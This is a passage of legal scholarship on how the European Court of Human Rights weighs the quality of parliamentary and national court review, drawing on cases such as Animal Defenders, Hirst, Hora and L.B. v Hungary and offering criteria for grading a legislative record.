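The Court described the quality of Parliament's review more favourably than the documents justify. The Joint Committee had expected an adverse ruling on a total ban and later accepted that ministers could properly take that risk. When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Bingham said Parliament had thought a violation possible but improbable. The Grand Chamber then stated that all the bodies involved had found the ban to be a necessary interference with Article 10. The legislative record is good largely because Parliament was candid about the legal risk. But the committee's acceptance of that risk is weaker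 evidence that the ban was proportionate than a finding of proportionality would have been.

The Court also relied little on the legislative record when it addressed newer media. Animal Defenders argued that singling out television and radio made no sense when the internet had become so influential. The Court replied that broadcasts still had a more immediate effect, and that it had seen no evidence of a serious enough shift in the United Kingdom. Parliament had last examined the ban ten years earlier, and Auld had already voiced his doubts. Hawath (2021) later argued that separate rules for broadcast and online political advertising had become untenable. She proposed extending the ban to digital platforms, so even someone who accepts the group's criticism could support a wider restriction.

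### Why the Court did not ask for the least restrictive rule

In paragraph 110, the European Court of Human Rights said the core issue for a general measure was whether the legislature had acted within its latitude when it adopted the measure and struck the balance it did. Judges who assess proportionality often ask whether a milder rule would have achieved the same aim, but the Court declined to make that the central question. It also did not require the United Kingdom to prove that its aim would fail without the ban.

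The Court reasoned that the Convention allows general rules even though they produce hard cases. It added that a rule that needs case-by-case decisions can cause uncertainty, litigation, delay and arbitrary treatment, and that the state is mainly responsible for assessing how people might abuse a looser rule.

Anyone caught by a general rule can propose the same rule with an exception for people like her, which always restricts less. The state would then have to prove that each proposed exception would defeat the rule's purpose, and it may have no evidence from its own country because it has never tried the exception. The judgment does not spell out this further difficulty.

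A 2006 survey of European broadcasting regulators, which the judgment quotes at length, reported that Switzerland and Denmark had responded to *VgT* by letting campaign groups advertise outside election periods. Animal Defenders was asking for much the same arrangement. Evidence about how those systems worked would have tested the British government's fears better than predictions made in 2002, but the Court did not ask for it.

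The Court did consider the proposed exception, but it asked only whether the authorities' fears about it were reasonable. The authorities feared that wealthy interests might evade spending caps by setting up many advocacy groups as fronts, and that officials who had to distinguish between advertisers might be accused of bias. The Court found these fears reasonable. Under this method, a milder alternative still matters, but the state needs only a reasonable ground for rejecting it. The state can establish such a ground more easily if the record shows that ministers and committees considered the alternative.

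### How narrow latitude became wide

At paragraph 104 the Court described the margin of appreciation as "in principle, a narrow one", but it widened the margin in three later passages. It held first that the quality of national review affects how the margin operates, and second that each state may shape its own vision of democracy and knows best how to protect it. Third, it found no European consensus. Of the 34 states it examined, 19 prohibited paid political advertising in some form. It counted only seven of these, besides the United Kingdom, as having wide bans, and most of the seven had allowed certain campaign groups or charities on air. The Court acknowledged a possible trend away from broad bans but gave more weight to the variety of national rules.

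In the later paragraphs of the judgment, the Court called the distinction between broadcasting and the internet "coherent" and the worry about case-by-case decisions "rational". These are undemanding standards for a restriction on political speech, since the Court had begun by repeating that a state must convincingly establish the need for any such restriction. The Court never said how wide the state's latitude had become by the end, but this wording suggests that it was wide.

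The legislative record seems to have helped the United Kingdom twice. It was one reason the Court allowed the country wider latitude, and the Court then gave it considerable weight when deciding whether the ban fell within that latitude. If the record was evidence that the ban was proportionate, the Court should have counted it only once.

### Nine votes to eight

The Court found no violation by nine votes to eight. The ECHR Blog's *Animal Defenders International v. UK Grand Chamber Judgment* (2013) described the judges as "divided to the bone". Animal Defenders called the judgment a profoundly sad day for democracy in an announcement reproduced in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Strasbourg ties itself in knots over advertising ban* (2013). In *Case law Strasbourg Animal Defenders v UK* (2013), O Fathaigh considered the judgment a substantial departure from the earlier cases and a new way of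 reviewing blanket bans. Lewis also saw a break with the recent case law.

Judge Nicolas Bratza, the British member of the Court, voted with the majority and wrote separately. He doubted whether the Court had decided *VgT* correctly, because it had concentrated on one sympathetic association instead of on the law. Few people object to an advertisement against cruelty to animals, but the same rule has to cover advertisements about abortion, immigration and climate change, where well-funded campaigns could do more damage. He thought states should have more latitude whenever they pass general laws to protect democracy from distortion. He also thought the depth of the British review strengthened a case that already had other support.

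The eight dissenters wrote two opinions, with different objections to the majority's judgment. Judges Ziemele, Sajó, Kalaydjieva, Vučinić and De Gaetano objected to the method. The Court had deferred to general measures mainly in cases about economic policy and elections, and in a few unusual cases about private life, and they saw no reason to extend this deference to political speech. In their view, it made no difference to the person whose right was limited whether the restriction came from a parliament, a court or an official. They accepted that a thorough debate could help the Court understand why a society needed a restriction, but thought it could not change how much latitude the state had. They also rejected the ban's logic. They wrote that it amounted to choosing to "lock the gates to the cricket field" instead of levelling the pitch, because a rule meant to help small groups compete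 with rich ones prevented the small groups from competing at all.

Judge Tulkens, joined by Judges Spielmann and Laffranque, accepted much of the majority's method. She agreed that the quality of parliamentary and judicial review matters, including to the margin, and accepted the sliding scale in paragraph 109. But she rated the British record lower than the majority did. The government could not point to any expert report on whether a narrower ban could work. The bodies involved had dismissed milder options as difficult, but only in general terms, and the foreign system they discussed most was that of the United States, which was too different to be a useful comparison. She also noted that a company could use animals to sell its products on television, while Animal Defenders could not reply there.

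Judging by their reasoning, twelve of the seventeen judges accepted that the quality of national review could affect how much latitude a state receives. Three of those twelve thought the review in this case was not good enough.

### The charge of a double standard

The five dissenters complained that the Court had found a ban unnecessary in Switzerland's democracy but an essentially identical one proportionate in Britain's. They could not see how this was compatible with a treaty that sets minimum standards for every member state.

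The Swiss and British cases differed in some ways. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights said that national television was the only way to reach the whole Swiss public, whereas Animal Defenders could publish its film on the internet, which had grown enormously since then. British parties received free airtime, which the Court considered relevant to the overall balance even though Animal Defenders did not benefit from it. The British government also argued that the Swiss association had been replying to the meat industry while Animal Defenders wanted to start a debate, but the Grand Chamber did not rely on this. The British ban was harsher in one respect, because it excluded political bodies whatever their advertisements contained.

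These differences probably don't fully explain why the two cases came out differently. The remaining difference is the record of how each country examined its ban. *VgT* refers to a message from the Swiss government to parliament and to a detailed judgment by the Swiss Federal Court, and Bratza remarked that the extent of parliamentary scrutiny in that case was unclear. If the record explains the different outcomes, the Court did apply a double standard, much as in Cumper and Lewis's example of two states with identical bans. A defender of the Court has to argue that Britain's inquiry revealed something about Britain that was not true of Switzerland, but the fear of front groups, on which the Court relied heavily, does not seem peculiar to Britain.

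The explanation also assumes that the Swiss judges would have received credit in 2001 for a better record. Nothing in *VgT* suggests this. The seven judges acknowledged that the Federal Court had discussed the general reasons for the ban at length but held that this was not enough.

### Did the process decide the case?

The majority called the parliamentary and judicial reviews "of central importance to the present case", but it also relied on the ban's limited scope, the lack of consensus and the other media open to the group. Comparing the case with *TV Vest* helps to separate these grounds, though only roughly. Norway's ban was also confined to one medium, and the applicants could use others. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that European practice varied, but still ruled unanimously against Norway. Those grounds were not enough in 2008, so something else must have made the difference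 in 2013.

The legislative record is one possible explanation. Norway's Supreme Court had examined the ban carefully and upheld it four to one, but noted that a majority in parliament now seemed to favour relaxing it. Britain's ban had recent and repeated support from every party. That support should be treated with some caution, because the parties had access to television through free broadcasts and campaign groups did not. Animal Defenders made this point, and the government answered that unregulated advertising in the United States had favoured established politicians even more. A unanimous vote is good evidence that a rule is fair between parties, but weaker evidence that it is fair to people outside Parliament.

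The other possible explanation for the outcome is that the Court changed the question. It asked whether Parliament had struck an acceptable general balance rather than whether the ban was necessary for this particular group, which made the British government's case much easier. Bratza's opinion suggests that he might have upheld the ban on that basis even with a less thorough legislative record.

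The two explanations overlap, because the new question has judges examine the legislature's choices, with particular attention to how well it made them. But the narrow vote suggests that the record was decisive, since the United Kingdom would have lost if even one of the nine judges in the majority would have changed sides without it. Only two judges sat in both *TV Vest* and *Animal Defenders*, and both had found a violation in the Norwegian case. Spielmann found one again, while Nina Vajić voted with the majority. She gave no separate reasons, so it is not known whether the British record persuaded her.

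## Reading and grading a legislative record

The majority in *Animal Defenders* and Judge Tulkens read the same British documents and disagreed about how good they were. The Court has no general doctrine for grading parliamentary debates, but its judgments contain four questions that a reader can ask of almost any record: whether the authorities studied the problem, whether they weighed the competing interests and the alternatives, whether they later revisited the rule, and whether national courts also tested it.

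The reader of a legislative record first has to state the dispute narrowly. In *Parrillo v Italy* (2015), a woman wanted to donate embryos left over from fertility treatment to research, which Italian law prohibited. The Grand Chamber accepted that the Italian parliament had heard from doctors, specialists and associations and had considered a range of scientific and ethical opinions. Judge Sajó, who dissented, pointed out that the debate had not dealt with embryos that, like hers, were already in storage when the law took effect.

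In *Procedural Rationality Review after Animal Defenders International*, the constitutional lawyer Patricia Popelier concludes from such cases that a court relying on a debate to justify a questionable law should check that legislators discussed the particular legal question and not just the general subject. A reader can check this by writing down who is complaining, which right she invokes and what exception she wants, and then searching the record for discussion of that exception.

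### Did the authorities study the problem?

In *Hatton v United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow complained that night flights ruined their sleep. Under a 1993 scheme, airlines received noise quotas, which they could use for a few loud aircraft or a larger number of quiet ones. The government relied on a 1992 study of sleep near airports, which found that aircraft noise of 80 to 95 decibels would wake an average person about one time in 75, and that 2 to 3% of people might be twice as likely to wake.

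A Chamber of the Court found a violation in 2001 because the government had not carried out "specific and complete studies". The Grand Chamber disagreed and set a lower standard. Its judgment, available on the BAILII database, requires "appropriate investigations and studies" for complex environmental and economic decisions, but not full data on every aspect. The Grand Chamber credited the United Kingdom with monitoring the noise over many years and limiting each scheme to five years. Residents had also been able to respond to a consultation paper and could have gone to court if officials ignored them.

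The record was weakest on the residents' most important complaint, that noise stopped them from falling asleep. The 1992 study measured how often noise woke people, and nobody had researched its effect on falling asleep before 1993. The government later acknowledged that it needed more research. Five dissenting judges objected to this gap and to economic evidence taken from aviation industry reports. The Grand Chamber's standard is sensible, since few governments could meet the Chamber's. But a study is not "appropriate" if it addresses a different question from the one in dispute, and the majority was generous in accepting this one.

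Popelier would question a legislature's evidence only if there are serious reasons to doubt it, partly because judges often cannot assess science. The Court found such reasons in *Smith and Grady v United Kingdom* (1999), about the dismissal of gay members of the armed forces. Civil servants in the defence ministry had written the supporting report, few people had responded to their survey, the interviews were not anonymous, and many of the questions were leading. In *Kiyutin v Russia* (2011), international health bodies agreed that travel restrictions on people with HIV had no public health justification, so the Court expected Russia to produce expert evidence that could rebut them. A reader without scientific training can check both how a study was conducted and whether expert bodies agree against it.

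### Did they weigh the interests and the alternatives?

The law challenged in *Evans v United Kingdom* (2007), the frozen-embryo case, had an unusually thorough legislative record. A committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, the government published two further papers, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. The Act let either partner withdraw consent at any time before the embryo was used, with no exceptions.

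The Grand Chamber accepted two reasons for having no exceptions. The first was that everyone who provided sperm or eggs would know in advance that nobody could use them without continuing consent. The second was that no court would have to compare one person's wish for a child with another's wish not to become a parent. Four judges dissented because the absolute rule left no room to consider that Ms Evans was losing her only chance of a genetic child. They objected to the rule's content, so even an excellent record could not have resolved their objection. The record did contain an account of the interests on both sides and a reason for refusing exceptions.

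In *Ognevenko v Russia* (2018), by contrast, the Court found almost no record of parliament's reasoning. The Russian railways had dismissed a train driver for taking part in a strike. The government could not show why parliament had chosen a complete ban on strikes by certain railway workers, what might happen without the ban, or whether anyone had considered a milder rule, such as requiring a minimum service during strikes.

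The Russian judge, Dedov, complained in his dissent, with some justification, that the majority had departed from *Animal Defenders*, in which the Court had said that the existence of a less restrictive rule was not the central issue. Popelier thinks the British authorities also dealt with narrower bans rather superficially, yet the Court praised them. A fair reader would ask of both countries whether anyone identified the most plausible narrower rule and gave a reason for rejecting it beyond calling it difficult.

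### Did they return to the rule?

*Shindler v United Kingdom* (2013) concerned the limit on how long British citizens could keep their vote after moving abroad. Parliament had set the limit at five years in 1985 and changed it twice before the case reached Strasbourg, to twenty years in 1989 and fifteen in 2000. According to Sales, the committee reports and later debates persuaded the Court that Parliament had tried to weigh the competing interests.

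Parliament abolished the limit in the Elections Act 2022. This suggests that the question was still open when Parliament returned to it, which is why later reviews are worth counting. The repeal does not show that the limit was disproportionate in 2013, since opinions and circumstances change. A government can also reissue the same justification every few years without looking at anything new, so a reader can check whether each review considered new evidence, new case law or an alternative that earlier reviews had missed.

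### Did national courts test it too?

In *Humpert and Others v Germany* (2023), four schoolteachers who were civil servants complained that the authorities had disciplined them for striking. German courts read the constitution as prohibiting all civil servants from striking. The Grand Chamber found no violation, with one judge dissenting.

The ban came from the courts' interpretation of the constitution, so there was no recent parliamentary debate to grade. The most important document was a 2018 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the Strasbourg case law on strikes and weighed the teachers' freedom of association against the state's duty to provide schooling. It also considered what the teachers had in place of strikes, including secure jobs and a right to adequate pay that they could enforce in court. So a careful national judgment can supply the weighing even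 where a legislature has not. But the European Court may have had diplomatic reasons for accepting the judgment. Nugraha's article on Strasbourg Observers describes the European Court's ruling as averting a conflict with the German constitution.

A national judgment adds little if the judges simply defer to parliament. When John Hirst and two other prisoners challenged the British voting ban in 2001, the High Court treated the matter as one for Parliament and did not assess proportionality itself. The Strasbourg judges later found that Parliament had not assessed it either. Anyone who reads only one institution's documents may assume that the other made the assessment.

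### Prisoner voting from 2005 to 2025

The ban on voting by convicted prisoners is the hardest test of these four questions, because the United Kingdom eventually built up a long record and still left the statute almost unchanged. The ban goes back to the Forfeiture Act 1870, and before that to the common-law idea that a felon suffered "civic death" (Lewis, 2006, *Difficult and slippery terrain*). Parliament re-enacted the ban in 1969 and 1983. In 2000 it gave the vote to prisoners awaiting trial, and a minister told the Commons that losing the vote was part of a convicted prisoner's punishment.

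In October 2005 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by twelve votes to five against the United Kingdom's ban on prisoners voting, in *Hirst v UK*. The Court acknowledged that an all-party conference on electoral law had unanimously recommended the ban in 1968, and that Parliament had implicitly endorsed it in 2000. But it counted neither as a substantive debate on whether the ban was still justified under modern penal policy and human rights standards. It also criticised the ban itself as a "blunt instrument" that took the vote from some 48,000 prisoners, whether they were serving one day or life.

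Lord Sumption, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, later objected to the Court's reading of this history. In his view, Parliament did not debate the ban in 1969 because the conference had already considered it and everyone agreed.

The government consulted the public in 2006 and 2009. In *Greens and M.T. v United Kingdom* (2010), the Court found another violation and gave ministers six months to propose legislation. That December they told Parliament that changing the law was "not a choice". They proposed to let prisoners serving less than four years vote unless the sentencing judge decided otherwise.

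The House of Commons debated prisoner voting on 10 February 2011. The day before, a committee had published a summary of evidence from a former Lord Chancellor and two human rights lawyers to help members prepare (UK Parliament, *Voting by convicted prisoners*, 2011). David Davis, the Conservative who moved the motion, asked whether giving prisoners the vote was right and who should decide (Channel 4 News, *MPs vote to keep ban on prisoners voting*). He predicted that a strong majority would force the government to tell the Court to "think again" (Hansard, *Voting by Prisoners Debate*, 2011). Kate Green, a Labour member, argued for ending the ban and admitted that disagreeing with so many colleagues was unnerving.

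The House voted by 234 to 22 for a non-binding motion that left such decisions to elected lawmakers and supported the existing ban. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hora v. the United Kingdom* (2025) recounts what followed. In November 2012 the government published a draft bill with three options: excluding prisoners serving four years or more, those serving more than six months, or all prisoners. A committee of twelve members from both Houses heard from academics, ministers, people who worked with prisoners and others. In December 2013 a majority recommended giving the vote to prisoners serving twelve months or less. The government replied that it was considering the matter but never introduced a bill.

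The Court continued to find violations, including in a 2015 judgment that covered 1,015 applications. In November 2017 the government proposed changes that did not need legislation. It would allow prisoners to vote while on temporary release, make clear that those on home detention curfew could already vote, and tell offenders at sentencing that they would lose the vote in prison. Ministers expected the temporary release change to affect up to 100 people at any one time. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with judgments, accepted these measures and closed the case in December 2018.

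Michael Hora was serving an indeterminate sentence for rape and sexual assault and could not vote in the December 2019 general election. He had already won three complaints in Strasbourg about earlier elections. On 23 September 2025, seven judges unanimously ruled against him.

The judges considered only whether applying the ban to Hora was proportionate, and declined to review the ban in the abstract. They cited later judgments that had allowed states to disenfranchise serious offenders, the British debates and consultations, and the Committee of Ministers' decision. They never held that the administrative measures had cured the fault found in *Hirst*. Glas (2025) argues in *Disenfranchisement and dialogue in Hora v. the United Kingdom* that a prisoner serving ten months might still win. Glas attributes the different results in *Hirst* and *Hora* entirely to the switch from reviewing the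 law to reviewing its effect on one man, and finds that hard to reconcile with legal certainty.

### Debate that rejects a right

The United Kingdom kept losing for eight years after the 2011 vote, so the debate alone does not explain why it lost in 2005 and won in 2025. The judgments from those eight years do not show that the Court thought the debate was poor, because the judges applied *Hirst* without assessing what Parliament had done since. Hora's lawyers did criticise the debate, arguing that most speakers had hardly tried to evaluate proportionality.

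The motion combined Davis's two questions. A vote that Parliament should decide the issue may strengthen Parliament's claim to authority, but it does not help an outsider judge whether the ban is proportionate. On the ban itself, Davis argued that "if you break the law you cannot make the law". If that argument is decisive, the prisoner's interest in voting carries no weight and no balancing is needed.

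To weigh a right, a legislature has to accept that the right matters and then explain why something else matters more, even for the person with the strongest claim. Here that might be a shoplifter who is in prison for a few weeks during an election. Lord Clarke, another Supreme Court justice, compared a sentence of 28 days with one of 28 years. He found it difficult to see how losing a say in five years of government could be proportionate for someone who might spend only fourteen days in prison. Lord Sumption thought missing an election was no more significant than missing a holiday or the only fine weather of the summer. Many people will find that dismissive, but he at least addressed the short-term prisoner's complaint.

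Supporters of the ban can reply that a legislature is entitled to believe prisoners should forfeit the vote, which is a serious view about punishment and citizenship. They are partly right, since the Court accepted that punishing crime and encouraging civic responsibility were legitimate aims, and a parliament can weigh a claim and then reject it. The problem with a complete forfeiture rule is that no fact about the sentence, the offence or the prisoner could change the result, and measuring how long members spoke would not reveal this.

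The joint committee weighed the relevant considerations much more fully, and it recommended a narrower ban than the one Parliament kept. A government should not get credit for a careful inquiry if it never answered the main recommendation. The grade has to reflect how thorough the inquiry was, what it concluded and how the authorities responded.

The same record gives much stronger support for denying the vote to Hora himself. None of the reforms proposed at Westminster would have given him the vote, and neither would a 2020 Scottish law that lets prisoners serving up to twelve months vote in Scottish elections. The European Court of Human Rights used the record in this limited way when it found no general support for giving the vote to people convicted of serious offences and serving long or indeterminate sentences. A record's grade therefore depends on the particular application of the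 rule, and this record deserves a fairly good grade for Hora and a poor one for the shoplifter.

Sales reads *Hora* as another case in which the Court gave wide latitude because of national engagement with the Convention. Glas shows that it is an awkward example, because the judges relied on the wide margin to justify looking only at Hora's circumstances and did not mention it when they assessed proportionality. No national court had considered whether the ban was proportionate in his case, so the Strasbourg judges had to assess that themselves.

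### What scholars would look for

Popelier, Eva Brems and Janneke Gerards have all written about how the Court uses, or should use, such records, but their accounts differ in substance.

Popelier starts from the purpose of the review. A court may use process as a substitute for judging a law's content, as an escape route from a politically awkward case, or to compensate for its own inability to judge the content. She prefers the third, and her four rules follow from it:

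1. Turn to process when the court cannot assess the merits of a case itself.
2. Let substantive arguments prevail where there are serious grounds for thinking that the law does or does not comply, and give process a larger role in hard cases.
3. Question the legislature's evidence only if there are serious reasons to doubt it.
4. Before using a debate to justify a questionable law, check that it covered the relevant legal questions.

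According to Popelier, Brems argues that examining the national process can usefully add to the Court's substantive review, but that rights protection may weaken if it replaces that review. Brems also sees a risk that states will think the Court biased if it praises some countries' institutions and ignores others'. Her concerns suggest applying the same standard to every country and keeping the grade separate from the final judgment on the law, though they do not explain how to grade a consultation.

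According to Gerards's typology, the Court in practice never relies on process alone, tends to turn to process in highly sensitive cases, and avoids telling parliaments how to organise their work. Its tendency to turn to process in sensitive cases is in tension with Popelier's first rule. A case can be politically sensitive even though its legal answer is fairly clear, and a court that turns to process there may be trying to avoid giving that answer.

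Kleinlein collects other scholars' proposals to examine who took part, how well the process represented the people affected, whether legislators engaged with minorities' views, and what evidence they had that the restriction was necessary. Kleinlein doubts that the Court can turn these proposals into precise criteria for so many different parliaments, since each can include people in its own way.

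Popelier's fourth rule is probably the most useful for grading a record, because it identifies the passages that matter. The criteria about participation fill a gap in her list, because a legislature can discuss the right legal question without hearing from anyone whose rights are at stake.

### Old laws, silent parliaments and referendums

For an old law, when it was last seriously examined matters more than when it was enacted. The 1968 conference was 37 years old when the Court decided *Hirst*, and penal policy and human rights law had changed considerably since then. A reader can list the changes that bear on the law's justification and check whether any later document deals with them. If nothing relevant has changed, an old inquiry may still be good evidence.

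A lack of parliamentary debate is harder to interpret. Popelier notes that members may leave a rule undebated because every party agrees with it, while a long debate may be a sign that the rule has human rights problems. A reader should therefore ask who took part in the consensus. The parties at the 1968 conference agreed, but convicted prisoners could not vote and so could not put electoral pressure on any party to disagree.

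The authorities may also have weighed the interests outside the chamber, in a ministry, a committee or a court. In *Ognevenko*, the Court was willing to consider a government report in the absence of a useful parliamentary debate, but it wanted precise figures on the damage from delayed trains and the danger from crowded platforms. If a search of these places finds nothing, the accurate entry is that there is no evidence of weighing, which is different from evidence that the authorities weighed the interests badly.

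A referendum produces a clear result but does not show why people voted as they did. The Swiss government said that voters in the 2021 climate referendum had rejected the means and not the goal, but the ballot could neither confirm nor refute this. A reader has to grade the preparation for the vote instead, by checking whether the official information explained how the proposal would affect the right, whether a parliament or court examined the text beforehand, and whether the people affected could vote. A referendum on letting prisoners vote would fail the last test unless the country first suspended its ban.

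Opinion polls are even weaker evidence. When the Supreme Court considered the British ban on prisoner voting in 2013, Lady Hale cited polls showing a substantial majority against relaxing it and said the courts should "tread delicately". The polls help explain why members of Parliament voted as they did, but they do not show that anybody considered the interests of short-term prisoners.

### Whether an outsider may grade a parliament

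In the United Kingdom, grading a parliamentary debate raises a constitutional problem because Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents courts from questioning debates or proceedings in Parliament. Lewis describes the resulting dispute in *Wilson v First County Trust* (2003), about a consumer credit law. The Court of Appeal had searched the debates for the law's purpose, found them confusing, and counted the lack of a clear policy reason against the law. Parliamentary officials were so worried that they took the unusual step of addressing the judges of the House of Lords. The judges decided that courts could use debates as background but could not count poor reasons against a statute.

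The Court took the opposite approach two years later in *Hirst*. Lewis suspects that it emphasised procedure because it did not want to rule more firmly on whether prisoners should vote. He thinks it ironic that the judgment seemed to require British courts to break one of their own constitutional principles. Judges Tulkens and Zagrebelsky, who voted with the majority, were also uneasy about assessing a legislature's debates, which they called "difficult and slippery terrain". Tulkens had evidently become more comfortable with the practice by the time of *Animal Defenders*.

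Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court returned to the problem in *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), a challenge to a law limiting child tax credit to two children per family. Lord Reed, the Court's president, said that judges may consult debates to understand a law's background and purpose, and to see whether members raised matters relevant to its compatibility with Convention rights. Judges may not treat a minister's or member's speech as Parliament's own reasons, because Parliament as a whole agrees only on the text of the law. They also may not assess the quality of the debate, or treat a poor or missing one as a reason for finding the law incompatible.

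Under these limits, a British court can give Parliament's judgment more weight because members considered an issue, but cannot give it less weight because they didn't. This protects free speech in Parliament, but it may also prevent a national court from saying openly that nobody weighed the right, even if that is the most important fact about the record. Sales, one of the seven justices, has also defended the Strasbourg Court's more searching approach. The two positions are compatible because Article 9 restricts British courts, not international ones.

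Judges have the strongest case for looking closely at a parliament's debate when the government relies on that debate as a defence. The person whose right is at stake must then be able to argue that the debate was not about her situation, and the judge has to read it to decide who is right. If the government does not rely on the debate, a judge can assess the law's effects without commenting on Parliament. *Hirst* went further by counting the missing debate against the state, and the five dissenters' objection is stronger on that point.

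Lord Reed's distinction between whether members raised an issue and how well they discussed it is useful outside Britain too. Foreign readers are poor judges of whether a speech was sincere, and may not realise that a parliament does its detailed work in committee. They can more reliably establish who examined which question, when, on what evidence and with what answer. The indicators below focus on these facts, though a reader still has to judge whether an answer was adequate.

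| Indicator | What supports it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody studied the disputed effect | *Hatton*, and the criticisms of the survey in *Smith and Grady* | The study answers a nearby question, or its authors have a stake in the result |
| The authorities gave a reason for rejecting the best narrower rule | *Evans*, and the lack of any such reason in *Ognevenko* | They consider only a weak alternative, or simply call every alternative difficult |
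| The people affected took part | The participation criteria that Kleinlein collects | Officials hear them after the decision, in staged deliberation |
| The authorities later reconsidered the rule | *Shindler* | They repeat the old justification without new evidence |
| A national court did its own weighing | *Humpert* | The court defers to a parliament that never weighed the right |
| The inquiry supports this application of the rule | *Hora*, where every reform proposal excluded the applicant | The inquiry recommended a different rule for other people |
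| The parties agreed | The 1968 conference on electoral law | The people affected had no party to speak for them |

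## How much latitude a good, poor or missing record earns

After grading a legislative record, a reader has to decide how much latitude it earns. In *Shindler*, on voters living abroad, the Strasbourg Court treated parliamentary scrutiny as one factor among several. When national judges have properly balanced two competing rights, the Court comes close to presuming that they reached an acceptable answer. In *L.B. v Hungary* (2023), it found a violation because it saw no sign that parliament had done any balancing.

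Ní Chinnéide (2024), in *Balancing Privacy and the Public Interest*, reads *Animal Defenders* as setting out a two-stage test. The Court first examines the general reasons for a rule and how well parliament reviewed them. It then examines what the rule does to the applicant, leniently if parliament's review was good and strictly if it was not. On this reading, even a good review does not exempt a restriction from the Court's scrutiny.

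### The strong reasons rule

National courts can earn more latitude than parliaments. The rule that gives them this latitude began as one short paragraph in *MGN v United Kingdom* (2011), in which a newspaper publisher complained that the House of Lords had ruled for the model Naomi Campbell. According to the legal blog Head of Legal, the Strasbourg judges said they would need strong reasons to replace the House of Lords' decision with their own view, or to prefer the minority of its judges to the majority. A close case therefore does not by itself give the Court a reason to intervene.

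In February 2012 the Grand Chamber stated the rule more fully in *Von Hannover v Germany (No. 2)*. Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband had complained that German courts allowed the press to publish pictures of them. Opinio Juris' *Standards of International Judicial Review* (2013) quotes the key passage. The Strasbourg judges need "strong reasons" to overrule national authorities that have balanced the two rights by the criteria set out in earlier judgments. Germany won, although it had lost an earlier case against the princess in 2004. Sales connects the rule with the Court's practice of setting out criteria that national judges can apply. Clearer criteria help those judges get the answer right more often and make it harder for the losing party to show a mistake in Strasbourg.

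The state can still lose under this rule, as Germany did on the same day in *Axel Springer v Germany*. German courts had imposed injunctions and fines totalling €11,000 on a newspaper publisher. *Grand Chamber seeks to clarify balancing of Article 10 and Article 8* (O Fathaigh, 2012) reports that the Court reaffirmed the rule but found the restrictions disproportionate, after noting that even lenient sanctions could have a chilling effect. The rule does not define a strong reason, and a judge who dislikes the result can usually find some criterion that the national court weighed badly. The rule therefore depends a good deal on the Strasbourg judges' restraint.

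The Court has since applied this approach beyond privacy and the press, to the expulsion of settled migrants in *Ndidi v United Kingdom* (2017) and *Levakovic v Denmark* (2018). In 2021 the Grand Chamber restated it for Article 8 in *M.A. v Denmark*, requiring national courts to have examined the facts carefully, applied human rights standards consistently with the Court's case law, and adequately balanced the individual's interests against the public's. It added that national decisions made without any real balancing are contrary to Article 8. A state whose courts reasoned well is therefore close to winning, while one whose courts gave no such reasoning may lose because of that.

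The extension to expulsion is harder to defend than the original rule. When a celebrity sues a magazine, both sides have a Convention right, and the national judge has no obvious reason to favour either. In an expulsion case the state is one of the parties, and too much deference always harms the migrant. There is still more reason to trust courts here than parliaments, because a judge knows the migrant's circumstances, while a legislature debates people in general.

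### Hungary's list of tax debtors

Since 1996 Hungary's tax authority had published the names of people with more than 10 million forints (about €28,000) in tax arrears. In 2006 parliament added a second list, for anyone who had owed that much tax for more than 180 days. The authority had to put each debtor's name and home address on its website and could not leave anyone out.

L.B. was an unsympathetic applicant. Hungarian courts found that in 2010 he had withdrawn 715 million forints, about €2 million, from the account of a company he used to run. He had paid no income tax on the money and had submitted fake invoices to explain where it went. His name and address appeared on the second list in January 2016. Within weeks an online media outlet turned the list into a "national map of tax debtors", with red dots marking the homes of 3,624 people. The authority removed him in 2019, when the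 debt became too old to enforce.

A Chamber of the Court found no violation in 2021, by five votes to two, partly because L.B. had not shown that publication had concretely affected his private life. The two dissenters called the list "a kind of modern pillory" and worried that burglars would assume the people on it were rich. In March 2023 the Grand Chamber reversed the result by 15 votes to 2 (European Court of Human Rights, *Systematic publishing of tax debtors’ personal data in Hungary breached the Convention*, 2023).

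In *Case of L.B. v. Hungary* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights began by giving Hungary wide latitude. Of 34 states surveyed, 21 allowed or required their authorities to name people who had not paid their taxes, though only eight published home addresses. The Court did not object to such a scheme in itself, even one that allowed no individual decisions. But it required the national authorities to have weighed the public interest in publication against four other considerations, and it searched the preparatory papers for signs that parliament had done so.

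| What the authorities had to consider | What the Court found in the papers |
|---|---|
| The public interest in publication | A wish to "whiten the economy" and collect more revenue, but no assessment of how the first list had affected taxpayers or why it was not enough |
| The nature of the information | Nothing on whether a home address was needed to deter people |
| The risk of harm to private life | Nothing on how members of the public might misuse an address |
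| The reach of the medium | Nothing on worldwide access or the likelihood that others would republish the list |
| Data protection principles | Little or nothing, and no attempt to limit the data to what the purpose required |

The Court concluded that Hungary had not shown that its legislature tried to strike a fair balance. It did not decide whether publishing this man's address was proportionate. It awarded him €20,000 in costs and no damages.

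### Should a bad process condemn a defensible rule?

Judge Kūris agreed that Hungary had violated Article 8 but rejected the majority's reasoning. In *Animal Defenders*, the Court had used a good parliamentary review as one argument for a ban and then assessed the ban's proportionality. In *L.B.* it reviewed parliament's work, found it inadequate and stopped there. Kūris complained that the majority had applied the earlier case "in reverse". He thought careful deliberation could help justify a borderline rule, but that a lack of it could not invalidate an acceptable one. To him, the majority seemed to care more about how parliament had discussed the rule than about the rule itself.

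Judges Wojtyczek and Paczolay, who dissented, also disputed the facts. Parliament had debated the first list in 1995, in four committees and several times in full session, where members spoke 49 times. They argued over whether the list was constitutional, and the government withdrew part of its proposal. The two judges thought this debate still counted, because the second list differed from the first only in how the published debt had arisen. They also called the result a "surprise judgment", pointing out that L.B. had not asked the Court to review the general scheme and that nobody had told the government it would have to defend parliament's work.

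The 1995 debate helps Hungary less than they suggest. Few Hungarians had internet access then, so members of parliament are unlikely to have considered what would happen if anyone in the world could look up a debtor's address. The complaint about notice is more serious, because a state that can lose over a thin record needs to know that the Court will examine the record and have time to produce the documents.

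The dissenters also had reason to call the result inconsistent. In *Correia de Matos v Portugal* (2018), the Court voted nine to eight to uphold a rule that prevented defendants from conducting their own defence without a lawyer. The two judges considered the Portuguese parliament's review of that rule very limited.

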